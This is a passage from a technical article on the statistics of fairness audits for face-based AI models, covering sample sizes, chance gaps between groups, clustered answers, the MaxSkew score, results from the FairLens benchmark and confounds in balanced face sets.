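A test can find a gap when the model treats both groups equally, or it can miss a real gap. The significance level is the risk of the first error that the tester accepts. Power is the probability of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists. Testers commonly choose a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, which leaves a one in five chance of missing a gap of the size the test was designed to detect.

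Singh and colleagues give a formula for the total number of people a fairness audit needs. For two groups of equal size, the number in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates, 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For accuracies of 95% and 90%, this is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 faces per group.

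| True rates in the two groups | Faces per group |
|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 60 |
| 90% and 80% | 200 |
| 95% and 90% | 430 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,560 |
| 92% and 90% | 3,200 |

The formula divides by the square of the gap, so detecting a smaller gap takes many more faces. With 14 race and gender cells, a tester needs about 6,000 faces in total to tell 95% accuracy from 90% in any chosen pair of cells, and about 45,000 to tell 92% from 90%. The balanced set that Kärkkäinen and Joo drew from FairFace has 534 faces for each pairing of race and gender. That is enough to detect the five-point gap, but a tester using it would miss the two-point gap about four times out of five.

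Testers also need more faces to compare rates near 50% than rates near 100%, because the answers vary more. This matters for questions without a right answer. For example, if a model said that about half of all people look trustworthy, the tester would need 1,560 faces per group to find a five-point gap between groups.

Singh and colleagues also let testers set a tolerance, the largest gap they will accept. The formula's denominator then becomes (gap − tolerance)². If the tolerance is 2 points and the true gap is 5, a tester needs about 1,200 faces per group, instead of 430, to find that the gap exceeds the tolerance.

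A gap between groups that is statistically significant on a small test set is likely to be an overestimate. With 100 faces per group and true accuracies of 95% and 90%, the true gap is 5 points, but the measured gap has to be at least 7 points to be significant.

More often, a small test will find no significant gap. A company that wants a clean result may be happy with that, but it is very weak evidence that the model is fair. Singh and colleagues suggest that companies testing their own models could instead start by assuming that the gap exceeds the tolerance. They would then need enough faces to rule this out.

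### Neyman allocation

Equal allocation is a good default, but it isn't always the most precise split. An extra face removes more uncertainty from a group whose results vary a lot than from one whose results hardly vary. Neyman allocation, a rule from survey statistics, therefore gives each group a share of the faces in proportion to its standard deviation σ, which for a rate is √(p(1 − p)):

share of group 1 = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂)

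If a model is right about 95% of faces in group A and 80% in group B, the standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.40. Splitting 1,000 faces in proportion to these standard deviations puts 353 in A and 647 in B. This reduces the margin of error on the accuracy gap from 4.0 percentage points with equal groups to 3.8.

This gain is small, and a wrong guess does more harm because giving the 647 faces to A raises the margin to 4.5 points. The tester can learn which group varies more from earlier audits or a small pilot. Singh and colleagues warn that adapting the main study to a pilot may bias the measured gap, and recommend combining the estimates from both to avoid this.

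The rule is more useful for numerical answers, where one group's results can vary several times as much as another's. Suppose a model's recommended salaries have a standard deviation of $5,000 for one group and $15,000 for the other. A test with 800 faces, three quarters of them from the second group, is then as precise as one with 1,000 faces split equally.

When one group is scarce, extra faces from the other soon help very little. If a model is 90% accurate on 100 faces from one group and 95% accurate on 100 faces from another, the margin of error on the accuracy gap is 7.3 points. Adding 900 faces from the second group lowers it to 6.0 points, but no number of them can bring it below 5.9.

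### Gaps that come from chance

When a test set has more than two groups, testers often report the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups. Chance widens this gap, even for a model that is equally accurate on every group. For example, if a model has a true accuracy of 90% in each of 14 race and gender cells, and each cell has 100 faces, then each measured accuracy has a standard error of 3 points. The highest and lowest of the 14 measurements will be about 3.4 standard errors apart on average, so the tester should expect to measure a gap of about 10 points.

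| Cells | Faces per cell | Total faces | Average gap from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 700 | 1,400 | 1.3 points |
| 7 | 200 | 1,400 | 5.7 points |
| 14 | 100 | 1,400 | 10 points |
| 70 | 20 | 1,400 | 28 points |
| 14 | 500 | 7,000 | 4.6 points |
| 14 | 2,000 | 28,000 | 2.3 points |

Balancing the cells doesn't remove this effect, which also makes comparisons between attributes unfair. If a tester groups 1,400 faces by race (seven groups) and separately by gender (two groups), a fair model will show a gap of 5.7 points by race and 1.3 by gender, and a careless reader will conclude that the model is more biased by race than by gender.

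Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the same thing happens with the ratio of best to worst, the largest distance from the average, and every other common summary of group differences they checked. For one of these, the variance between groups, they give a simple correction:

corrected variance = variance of the measured rates − average squared standard error

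If the accuracies of the 14 cells have a standard deviation of 4 points, their variance is 16. Sampling error accounts for 9 of this, leaving 7, which corresponds to a true standard deviation of about 2.6 points. If subtracting the sampling error leaves a negative variance, the tester reports zero.

Confidence intervals for the variation in accuracy between groups are hard to calculate correctly. The usual method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the faces already in the set and recalculates the variation each time. But each new sample adds sampling error to the error already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups averaging 50 people, with the same true accuracy in each. In 1,000 runs, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals for the variance between groups never included the true value of zero. A version that subtracts both sources of error included it more than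 99% of the time.

The choice of method can change the conclusion drawn from real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then measured how often it correctly identified the high earners in each group. The ordinary method showed clear differences by race and by age. After the correction, they could no longer rule out that the groups were equal. The true differences may still be large, since the smallest age group had only about 15 people in the test data.

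### Multiple comparisons

Testing every pair of cells separately can produce false alarms. Fourteen cells form 91 pairs, so if the model is fair and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester should expect four or five "significant" gaps by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which keeps the risk of even one false alarm below 5%. For 91 pairs, the significance level for each test is 0.05 / 91, or about 0.055%. In cells of 100 faces with accuracy around 90%, a gap then has to reach almost 15 points to be significant. In the sample-size formula, 1.96 becomes 3.46, so telling 95% accuracy from 90% takes a little over 1,000 faces per cell instead of 430.

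Planning fewer comparisons reduces the number of faces each cell needs. If the tester decides before seeing any results to compare 13 cells with one reference cell, about 770 faces per cell are enough. A tester who looks at all the results and then tests only the worst cell has in effect made every comparison, so 770 faces per cell are no longer enough.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps that pass, rather than the risk of having any. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which proposes a way to train models without reacting to chance gaps, applied the method to about 221 overlapping groups in the same kind of census data, and about 61 passed. At the 5% level it used, perhaps three of the 61 would be false alarms. That is acceptable for deciding where to look next, but Bonferroni is safer for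 publicly accusing a model of discriminating against a particular group.

### Why more questions don't replace more faces

Adding new faces to a test set is expensive, but asking a model another question about a face costs almost nothing, so a benchmark can collect many answers from few faces. GRAS, a bias benchmark for VLMs, asks 500 questions about each face, so 100 faces would produce 50,000 answers.

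These answers aren't independent. If something about one woman's photograph makes a model see her as unfriendly, it will probably affect many of the 500 answers about her. The correlation r measures how much answers about the same face resemble each other, and equals the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between faces. With m questions per face, clustering multiplies the variance of the average score by the design effect:

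design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally precise. If r is only 0.05, the design effect for 500 questions is 1 + 499 × 0.05, or about 26, so the 50,000 answers are only as precise as about 1,900 independent ones.

| Faces | Questions per face | Answers | Effective sample size |
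|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 1,450 |
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 1,900 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 14,500 |

However many questions the tester asks, the effective sample size can't exceed the number of faces divided by r, so 100 faces give the equivalent of at most 2,000 independent answers. Telling 92% from 90% takes about 3,200 per group, which requires more than 160 faces in each group. Extra questions let the tester look for more kinds of bias, but reporting each of the 500 separately brings back the problem of multiple comparisons. Even with a fair model, about 25 questions would show a significant gap between a given pair of groups by chance.

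Questions can also be near-copies of each other. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that test prompts often come from a modest number of templates, so the number of prompts overstates how much information they provide. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

Real correlations can be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, builds an average of about 45 questions from each underlying rule. Models tended to get all the questions from a rule right or all of them wrong, with a correlation of about 0.9, so the whole benchmark was equivalent to only about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation raised the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5, too wide to separate Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, which were within a point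 of each other. Answers about faces are probably less correlated, since a face doesn't determine the answer to every question, but r is rarely obvious in advance.

The number of faces each group needs also depends on what the tester measures. In an experiment on documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 rows of data were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A face set can likewise be worth a different number of independent observations for salary recommendations than for smile detection, so each measure needs a separate estimate.

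The same arithmetic applies when a test set includes several photographs of the same person, as CelebA and FHIBE do. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) examined programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. If the number of photographs per person stays the same, including ten times as many people narrows the confidence interval for the error rate to about a third of its width.

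Testers can get a valid margin of error without estimating r by averaging all the answers about each person into one score and calculating the margin from those scores. The sample size is then the number of people. Clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for questions that come in groups, work in much the same way when groups differ in size. With few people, intervals that correct for grouping are still slightly too narrow. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts from each, 95% intervals based on the effective sample size contained the true rate 93.0% of the time. A further adjustment for the number of people raised this to 94.7%.

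### Groups that stay too small

A tester who can't find more faces can use a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with a prior, a starting assumption about which rates are plausible. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for small groups and an ordinary Wald test for large ones. It counts favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group, and treats the group as small if any of the four counts is below 30. The Bayesian method draws many pairs of rates that fit the data and the prior, one for the group and one for everyone else, and reports a gap if the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero.

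The default prior treats every rate as equally likely. If a model is right about all five faces in a group, its estimated accuracy is 86%, with a range from 54% to nearly 100%. This reflects the uncertainty better than 100% plus or minus zero, but the range is far too wide to be useful.

If a group is too small, no method can show that a model treats it worse. When a model gives 90% of all people an unfavourable answer, Ferrara and colleagues calculate that a group needs at least 35 members before the test can show that it is worse off, even if every member gets the unfavourable answer. In a group of 34 treated like everyone else, all 34 would get that answer by chance about 2.8% of the time, just over the 2.5% that the test allows in each direction. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* also explains that flagging every gap above a fixed threshold gives false alarms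 in small groups and misses smaller but well-supported gaps in large ones.

Testers can also borrow information from other groups. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) describes a smoothed estimate that adds imaginary cases to each group's data. If the model is right for 90% of people overall, a tester could add ten imaginary faces with nine right answers. A group with five right answers out of five then scores 14 out of 15, or 93%.

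Smoothing makes small groups' scores much less erratic, but it can hide the problem the tester is looking for. If the model is right about only six of ten faces in a small group, smoothing raises its score from 60% to 75% and halves the gap from the overall rate. Merging the group with a larger one has the same drawback. Both methods rely on the small group being similar to the others, and the test is meant to find out whether it is.

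The remaining option is to report the result as unresolved. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* shows how often this will happen in simulated data where a model recognises 85% of relevant cases in a large reference group and 70% in a small one. The test detected this 15-point gap in about 9% of runs with 5 cases in the small group, 52% with 30, and 95% with 120. The ordinary power formula gives about 121 cases for 95% power, almost the same as the simulation, so testers can work out in advance which groups are likely to stay unresolved.

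*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends publishing the measured gap for these groups anyway, along with its confidence interval, the number of people and the smallest gap the test could have detected. This is better than leaving the groups out, which Lum and colleagues warn can marginalise their members further. But those members still don't learn whether the gap is real, and a company could treat "unresolved" as permission to do nothing. If there is reason to suspect harm, the tester can look for other evidence, such as which facial features the model relies on.

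### What ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires

The international biometrics standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), is the closest thing to an official rule on sample size. It requires testers to write a plan before they start. The plan must state the groups, the size of difference the testers want to detect, a target sample size, and target rates for false alarms and missed differences. It should also describe the planned statistical tests and the expected uncertainty. An annex works through an example of estimating sample size.

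The standard leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a gap is acceptable. It also says testers should not infer a person's group from the face image, which is how FairFace and many other sets got their labels.

The standard covers systems that enrol and recognise people, such as passport gates, and explicitly excludes programs that estimate gender, age or emotion. Most VLM tests are therefore outside its scope, including those in which a model is asked who looks trustworthy or what salary someone should get. ISO/IEC registered a revision as a new project in January 2025, and its scope still refers to biometric enrolment and recognition. VLM testers can still follow the planning rules voluntarily. If they published their plan before the test, readers could check that nobody chose the groups or the number of faces after seeing the results.

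## How the mix of faces changes a bias score

Testers usually summarize the differences between groups in a single number. Some of these numbers change with the mix of faces in the set, even if the model treats every person as before.

### Scores built from each group's own results

Suppose r_g is a model's rate for group g, such as the share of that group's faces that the model calls suspicious. There are K groups, r̄ is the plain average of their rates, and w_g is group g's share of all the faces.

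| Score | Formula | Does it depend on the groups' shares of the set? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | r_max − r_min | No |
| Rate ratio | r_max / r_min | No |
| Standard deviation across groups | √(Σ(r_g − r̄)² / (K − 1)) | No |
| Worst-group accuracy | the lowest accuracy of any group | No |
| Overall rate | Σ w_g × r_g | Yes |
| MaxSkew | the highest ln(share of top results / expected share) | Yes |

The gap is the most common measure. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues subtract women's rate of "Yes" answers from men's and keep the sign, so readers can see which gender gets more "Yes" answers. With more than two groups, the gap depends only on the highest and lowest rates. Rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 5% have the same gap as rates of 1%, 1%, 5% and 5%, but their standard deviations are 2.0 and 2.3 points. Lum and colleagues found the gap and the ratio in Microsoft's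 Fairlearn toolkit, but found no fairness tool that reported the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

The ratio depends on which answer the tester counts. If a model calls 2% of one group and 1% of another suspicious, the ratio is 2. If the tester instead counts the people the model doesn't call suspicious, the rates are 99% and 98%, and the ratio is 1.01.

An overall rate lies between the lowest and highest group rates, so changing the mix of the same groups can't move it by more than the gap between those two rates. If the groups' rates are within one point of each other, an uneven set shifts the overall rate by at most one point.

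The scores marked "No" can still depend on the mix *within* each group. Suppose a model calls 4% of men and 2% of women suspicious, whatever their race. If 75% of the Black faces in a set are men, but only 50% of the white faces are, the tester will measure a rate of 3.5% for Black people and 3% for white people. This race gap comes entirely from the gender mix, and balancing race and gender jointly would remove it. An uneven set also has smaller groups, which widen the measured gap by chance.

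### How MaxSkew works

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) introduced MaxSkew at LinkedIn, in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, to check whether searches for job candidates over-represented some groups. Berg and colleagues applied it to contrastive models, examining the top 1,000 faces for texts such as "a photo of a smart person". *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) lists six papers that have adopted it.

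For each group, the tester calculates

skew = ln(share of the top k results / expected share)

and MaxSkew is the highest skew of any group. In LinkedIn's example, 32,000 men and 48,000 women qualify for a job, so the expected shares are 40% and 60%. If the top 100 results are 20 men and 80 women, the skew is ln(0.2 / 0.4) = −0.69 for men and ln(0.8 / 0.6) = 0.29 for women, and MaxSkew is 0.29. (The paper gives about −0.3 for men, which is the base-10 logarithm, although its formula uses the natural one.)

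Raising e to the power of the score turns it back into a ratio. A MaxSkew of 0.29 means the most over-represented group has 1.33 times its expected share. A score of zero means every group has exactly its expected share.

The highest possible score depends on the number of groups. It is ln 2, or 0.69, for two groups that each have an expected share of one half, and ln 7, or 1.95, for seven equal groups. This makes gender and race scores hard to compare. One version of CLIP scored 0.233 for gender and 0.549 for race on FairFace, and Berg and colleagues conclude that its racial bias is more than twice its gender bias. But these scores are 34% and 28% of their maximums. FairFace's validation split is also 19% White, so if the expected share were one seventh for each race, a search whose results didn't depend on race would still score about 0.29.

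MaxSkew can also stay low when a search leaves out an entire group. If there are seven equal groups and the results are split evenly among only six, each of those six has 7/6 of its expected share, and MaxSkew is only 0.15. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) avoids this by taking the largest skew in either direction. A missing group then makes the score infinite, so the tester has to add a small correction or report the missing group separately.

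Some papers use the name "Max Skew" for a different measure. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025), it compares how closely each group's faces match a text on average, without using a list of top results or an expected share.

### Choosing the expected share

Suppose 57% of the faces in a set are men. A search that ignores gender will return about 57 men in every 100 results. If the tester sets the expected share of men at one half, MaxSkew is ln(0.57 / 0.5), or 0.13. If the expected share is the set's own share, MaxSkew is ln(0.57 / 0.57), or zero.

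Geyik and colleagues leave the choice of expected share open, and mention a baseline population, a legal requirement or a voluntary commitment as possible sources. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses each group's share of the images being searched. This is the better choice for testing whether the model favours a group. *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (2020) points out that zero skew means each group appears in proportion to its numbers only if the expected share equals the group's underlying share. A fixed share of one half suits a different goal, such as showing users as many women as men.

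Using the set's own share gives a blind search the right score, but a biased search's score still depends on the mix of faces. In the next table, each man is always twice as likely as each woman to reach the top results.

| Men in the set | Men in the results | MaxSkew, expected share one half | MaxSkew, set's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 0.29, favouring women | 0.51, favouring men |
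| 50% | 67% | 0.29, favouring men | 0.29, favouring men |
| 57% | 73% | 0.37, favouring men | 0.24, favouring men |
| 80% | 89% | 0.58, favouring men | 0.11, favouring men |

In the first row, using a fixed share of one half gives the wrong direction of the bias. The simplest solution is to calculate the chance that a man in the set appears in the results and the chance that a woman does, then report the ratio, which is 2 in every row. In a balanced set, the two versions of MaxSkew give the same score.

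Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, report gender scores for one version of CLIP of 0.114 on UTKFace, 0.218 on FairFace and 0.478 on FACET. Their method aims for equal shares. With an expected share of one half, a score of 0.478 means that 81% of the results are one gender. A blind search would get the same score on a set that was 81% male. FACET has many more men than women in some occupations, such as 3,768 men and 403 women labelled "lawman", so its mix may explain much of the high score.

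Han and colleagues' method reduced the FACET score to 0.053, which means the results had nearly equal numbers of men and women. That is good if the aim is equal visibility. But if 75% of the people in a set are men and half the people in the results are women, each woman is three times as likely to appear as each man.

Scores also differ between sets for reasons other than the mix. Berg and colleagues also found a much higher gender score on FairFace (0.233) than on UTKFace (0.034), although both sets have a fairly even gender split. The two papers tested the same version of CLIP on UTKFace and got 0.114 and 0.034, so the search texts and images probably matter too. A change in MaxSkew is informative only if the tester keeps all of these the same.

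### MaxSkew by chance

Even in a perfectly balanced set, a search that ignores gender rarely returns exactly 50 men and 50 women. The number of men in the top 100 has a standard deviation of 5, so a typical result is 54 people of one gender and 46 of the other. MaxSkew is then ln(0.54 / 0.5), or about 0.08. Averaging over many search texts doesn't bring the score down to zero, because the score is never negative, so opposite errors can't cancel.

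| Groups of equal size | Average score of a blind search, top 100 | Average score of a blind search, top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

These averages assume a set much larger than the list of results. A longer list reduces the noise, but a list that includes most of the set can't be very skewed. In a balanced set of 1,505 faces, men can make up at most 75% of the top 1,000, so the gender score can't exceed 0.41 however biased the model is. A model's score means little unless it is clearly higher than the scores the same results get when the group labels are shuffled.

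### FairLens

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, September 2026), a benchmark from the Vector Institute in Toronto, tests how generative VLMs answer questions about hiring, law and healthcare. Its 1,505 faces are a 10% sample of UTKFace's adults aged 25 to 65, stratified by race, gender and age together. Because the allocation was proportionate, the faces are far from balanced.

| Attribute | Faces in each group |
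|---|---|
| Gender | 855 men, 650 women |
| Race | 622 White, 353 Black, 276 Indian, 171 Asian, 83 Other |
| Age | 519 aged 25–29, 876 aged 30–59, 110 aged 60–65 |

Some combinations of race, gender and age have very few faces. If the three were unrelated in the set, it would have about five Asian women aged 60 to 65.

Each model answers 69 questions about every face, for a total of 103,845 answers. Of the 69 questions, 38 are multiple choice and 31 require free-text answers. Some multiple-choice questions supply the relevant facts. For example, the model is told that a candidate has enough experience and qualifications for a job, then asked whether to invite them to an interview. The correct answer is "Cannot tell" for 21 of the 38, such as whether the person looks more like a criminal or a law-abiding civilian.

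Khazaie and colleagues measure equal treatment and proper abstention separately:

- The parity gap is the largest difference between groups in the rate of adverse answers, such as "Suspect", "Sick" or a refusal to interview a qualified candidate.
- Soundness is the share of multiple-choice answers that follow the facts in the question, or say "Cannot tell" when the face isn't enough.
- The association rate is how often a model assigns a role or status, such as "nurse" or "criminal", when it should say "Cannot tell". The association gap is the largest difference in this rate between groups.
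- The free-text bias rate is the share of written answers that another language model flags as biased.

All eight models they tested are older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026.

| Model | Soundness | Parity gap (points) | Association rate | Association gap (points) | Free-text bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 0.4 | 5.4% | 7.1 | 12.2% |
| InternVL3 | 88.1% | 0.3 | 7.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
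| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.7% | 2.0 | 13.1% | 11.7 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 0.2 | 6.9% | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8% | 1.2 | 31.9% | 8.1 | 11.2% |
| CogVLM | 62.3% | 2.1 | 30.6% | 2.7 | 21.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0% | 4.0 | 82.2% | 9.3 | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 21.9% | 6.2 | 99.0% | 0.7 | 14.6% |

The mix of questions affects these scores just as the mix of faces does. The table gives the three domains equal weight, although there are 21 multiple-choice questions on hiring, nine on law and eight on healthcare. With this weighting, GPT-5.2 has higher soundness than Qwen3-VL, 77.1% against 65.8%. If every question counted equally, Qwen3-VL would be slightly ahead, with 75.3% against 74.1%, because it did much better on hiring.

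GPT-5.2's low soundness on hiring (67.4%) may come partly from refusals. A reply that matches none of the options counts as unsound but not as adverse, so a model that refuses often can have low soundness and a small parity gap.

The free-text results are harder to interpret. Some questions ask what might make an observer wrongly see the person as a threat, which prompts the model to discuss appearance. The bias rates also depend on another language model's judgement.

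### The ninefold healthcare ratio

InternVL3 gave adverse answers to 0.9% of the healthcare questions about Black people and 0.1% of those about Asian people. The gap is 0.8 percentage points, but the first rate is nine times the second. Khazaie and colleagues use this example to show that a small absolute difference can be a large relative one. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio is based on very few answers.

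Six healthcare questions have an adverse option, so the 353 Black faces produced 2,118 answers, of which about 19 (0.9%) were adverse. The 171 Asian faces produced 1,026 answers, of which only one (0.1%) was adverse. A second adverse answer about an Asian person would have roughly halved the ratio between the two rates.

If a and b are the two counts of adverse answers, an approximate 95% confidence interval for a ratio of small rates runs from

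ratio / exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)) to ratio × exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

With counts of 19 and 1, the unrounded ratio is 9.2, with an interval from about 1.2 to 69. The approximation used for this interval is poor when a count is one, but an exact method gives an even wider interval, from about 1.5 to 380.

Both intervals are valid only if the answers are independent, but answers about the same face are probably related. The 19 adverse answers could involve as few as four people. Comparing four of 353 Black people with one of 171 Asian people would give a ratio of about 2, which could easily be chance.

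Black and Asian people also have the highest and lowest rates of any race groups, so their difference is the largest among the ten possible pairs. Even if the answers were independent, it would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons. The result is a reason to test InternVL3 on more faces, but it doesn't establish that the model treats Black patients worse than Asian patients.

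Balancing the set while keeping the total at 1,505 faces would help only a little, because with 301 Asian faces the tester would still expect about two adverse answers. To estimate the ratio to within a factor of two, the tester would need roughly 1,500 Asian and 1,500 Black faces, and more if answers about the same face are related.

Khazaie and colleagues acknowledge that they report no confidence intervals or significance tests. Other researchers can't easily add them, because Vector Institute's *FairLens* page includes the questions and demographic labels but not the models' answers. Publishing the answers for each face would let readers see how many people each rate is based on.

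Some other ratios are much better supported. Qwen2.5-VL gave adverse answers to 3.5% of the hiring questions about men and 0.8% of those about women, a ratio of 4.2. The ratio is based on about 510 adverse answers about men and 90 about women. Its interval runs from about 3.4 to 5.3 if the answers are independent, and the lower end stays above 1.6 even if all 17 answers about each person were the same. But the men in the set may be older than the women, so age could explain part of the difference.

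### Equal treatment is not safe treatment

In FairLens, Llama 3.2 Vision assigned a role or status in 99.0% of the cases where it should have said "Cannot tell" because the face didn't show the answer. The rates for different groups were within 0.7 percentage points of each other, so a tester who looked only at this gap would rank Llama as the fairest of the eight models. This is the clearest evidence in FairLens that a model can treat groups equally and still be unsafe to use.

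The gap is small partly because the model makes a judgement so often. If it makes one 99% of the time, the rates for two groups of equal size can differ by at most two points. The association gap also measures only whether the model made a judgement, not which one. Llama could call every man a doctor and every woman a nurse and still have an association gap of zero.

Llama's answers did differ between groups. It had the largest parity gap of the eight models, 6.2 points on average, and gave adverse answers to 58.0% of the healthcare questions about men and 46.2% of those about women. The ratio between these rates is only 1.3, much smaller than the ninefold ratio between InternVL3's rates for Black and Asian people, but the difference affects far more people. For every 1,000 healthcare questions about each gender, Llama gave about 118 more adverse answers about men, while InternVL3's two rates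 differed by eight per 1,000.

Llama's soundness was 7.0% on legal questions and 4.4% on healthcare questions. The right answer to seven of the eight healthcare questions is "Cannot tell". The right answer to the other is to trust a qualified doctor's medical advice. Llama gave that answer for at most about 35% of the faces, and only if all its sound healthcare answers were to this question. So it often failed to follow the facts it was given, and it also guessed when it had none.

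Ovis2.5 had the opposite pattern. It made unsupported judgements in only 5.4% of cases, but its association gap was 7.1 points, ten times Llama's. Ranking the models by this gap would put Llama first and Ovis2.5 fifth, although Ovis2.5 would be much less likely than Llama to make an unsupported judgement about a person from any group.

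## What differs between groups even in a balanced set

Balancing a face set gives each group the same number of photographs, but the photographs can still differ in other ways. In a set of 500 men and 500 women, the women may be younger or smile more, and more of the men may be outdoors. If a difference like this also affects the model's answers, it is a confound, and the tester will measure a gap between men and women that comes partly from age, expression or setting.

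Suppose 70% of the women in a balanced set are smiling but only 40% of the men. A model calls 60% of smiling people and 30% of unsmiling people friendly, whatever their gender. It will then call 51% of the women and 42% of the men friendly. The size of this false gap is

gap from the confound = difference in how common the feature is × effect of the feature on the answer

or 0.3 × 0.3, which is 9 points. Adding more faces of the same kind only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number. To find that the model ignores gender, the tester has to compare smiling women with smiling men and unsmiling women with unsmiling men, which requires a label for expression on every face. A confound can also hide a real gap. If the model favoured men by 9 points among people with the same expression, the women's extra smiles would cancel this out.

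Whether to remove a confound depends on what the tester wants to know. If women smile more than men in the pictures users upload, as well as in the test set, the model will call them friendly more often, and a test of what users experience should count that difference. To learn whether the model reacts to gender itself, the tester should control for smiling.

### What a tight crop removes

Many face sets contain only the face and a narrow border around it, which removes some confounds and leaves others.

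| Difference between groups | After a tight crop |
|---|---|
| Background and nearby objects | Mostly gone |
| Body pose and hidden limbs | Gone |
| Clothing | Mostly gone, but collars, scarves and hats can remain |
| Hair | Partly visible |
| Age, expression, make-up and glasses | Still there |
| Angle of the head | Still there |
| Lighting and colour | Still there |
| Sharpness | Still there, and sometimes worse |
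| Source, such as a studio or a phone | Often still recognisable |

A face that is small in the original photograph has few pixels, so it can look less sharp when enlarged. In FHIBE, Sony's set of photographs from consenting people, face crops range from 85 × 144 to 5,820 × 8,865 pixels. If one group tends to stand further from the camera, its faces will look blurrier once software resizes all the crops to the same size.

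Crops also vary in how tight they are. Xiang and colleagues doubled the size of the box around each face in FHIBE, so some hair, clothing and background remain. They also made a version with aligned faces, which required the eyes and mouth to be visible. This reduced the set from 10,941 face images to 8,370 and left out 157 of the 1,981 people. If sunglasses or face coverings are more common in one group, this step will remove more of that group's pictures and change who is left in it.

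### Guessing gender from the rest of the picture

In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), Hirota and colleagues measured how much the rest of a photograph reveals about a person's gender. They drew equal numbers of images of men and women from each of four sets and reduced every image to one kind of information. They shrank it to a grid of 8 × 8 patches to keep colour and lighting, blacked out the person to keep the background, or kept only a list of the objects a detection program had found. They trained classifiers to guess the person's gender from what was left. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

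| Set | Lighting | Colour | Background | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 51.0% | 56.3% | 60.9% | 76.3% |
| FACET | 49.9% | 57.0% | 62.1% | 70.6% |
| MIAP | 51.7% | 57.5% | 58.3% | 73.3% |
| PHASE | 60.1% | 68.0% | 66.3% | 81.3% |

The object lists can include clothes, such as a skirt listed alongside a tennis racket in one example. Part of the high accuracy in the last column therefore probably comes from how men and women dress, not from where they are or what they are doing.

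A difference between the groups is a confound only if the model reacts to it, so Hirota and colleagues next edited the images and measured the bias scores again. They shifted the colours, changed the brightness, blurred the background, or blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects. In a check with human viewers, the edits didn't affect how people saw the person's gender.

They tested six generative VLMs, including versions of LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and InternVL, and five contrastive models, three of them versions of CLIP. All are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The generative models answered questions such as "Is this person selfish?", and the bias score was the difference between men's and women's rates of "Yes". For the contrastive models, it was MaxSkew. The effect of an edit was

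change = 100 × |original score − new score| / |original score|

Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the generative models' scores by between 1% and 49%, depending on the model and the set. Weak blurring of the background changed them by up to 175%, and strong blurring by up to 203%. The contrastive models' scores changed by up to 43% with weak blurring and 51% with strong blurring. Changing the brightness always changed the generative models' scores by less than 10%. This supports the idea that confounds are responsible, since lighting carried almost no information about gender in three of the four sets.

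The percentages probably make some of the changes sound larger than they were. If a model answers "Yes" one percentage point more often for men, and after blurring answers "Yes" 0.75 points more often for women, the score changes by 175%. Hirota and colleagues left out original gaps under half a point, but a gap just above that limit can still produce a huge percentage. The formula also ignores direction, so a change of 175% could mean that the bias reversed or became 2.75 times as large.

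Some of the effect may come from the edits themselves. On COCO-gender, weak, medium and strong blurring changed one LLaVA model's score by 166%, 184% and 176%, respectively. Even a weak blur may hide everything that matters to the score, or the model may be reacting to the blur itself. Sets and features that revealed more about gender tended to produce larger changes, but the correlation was only 0.31 for generative models and 0.54 for contrastive ones.

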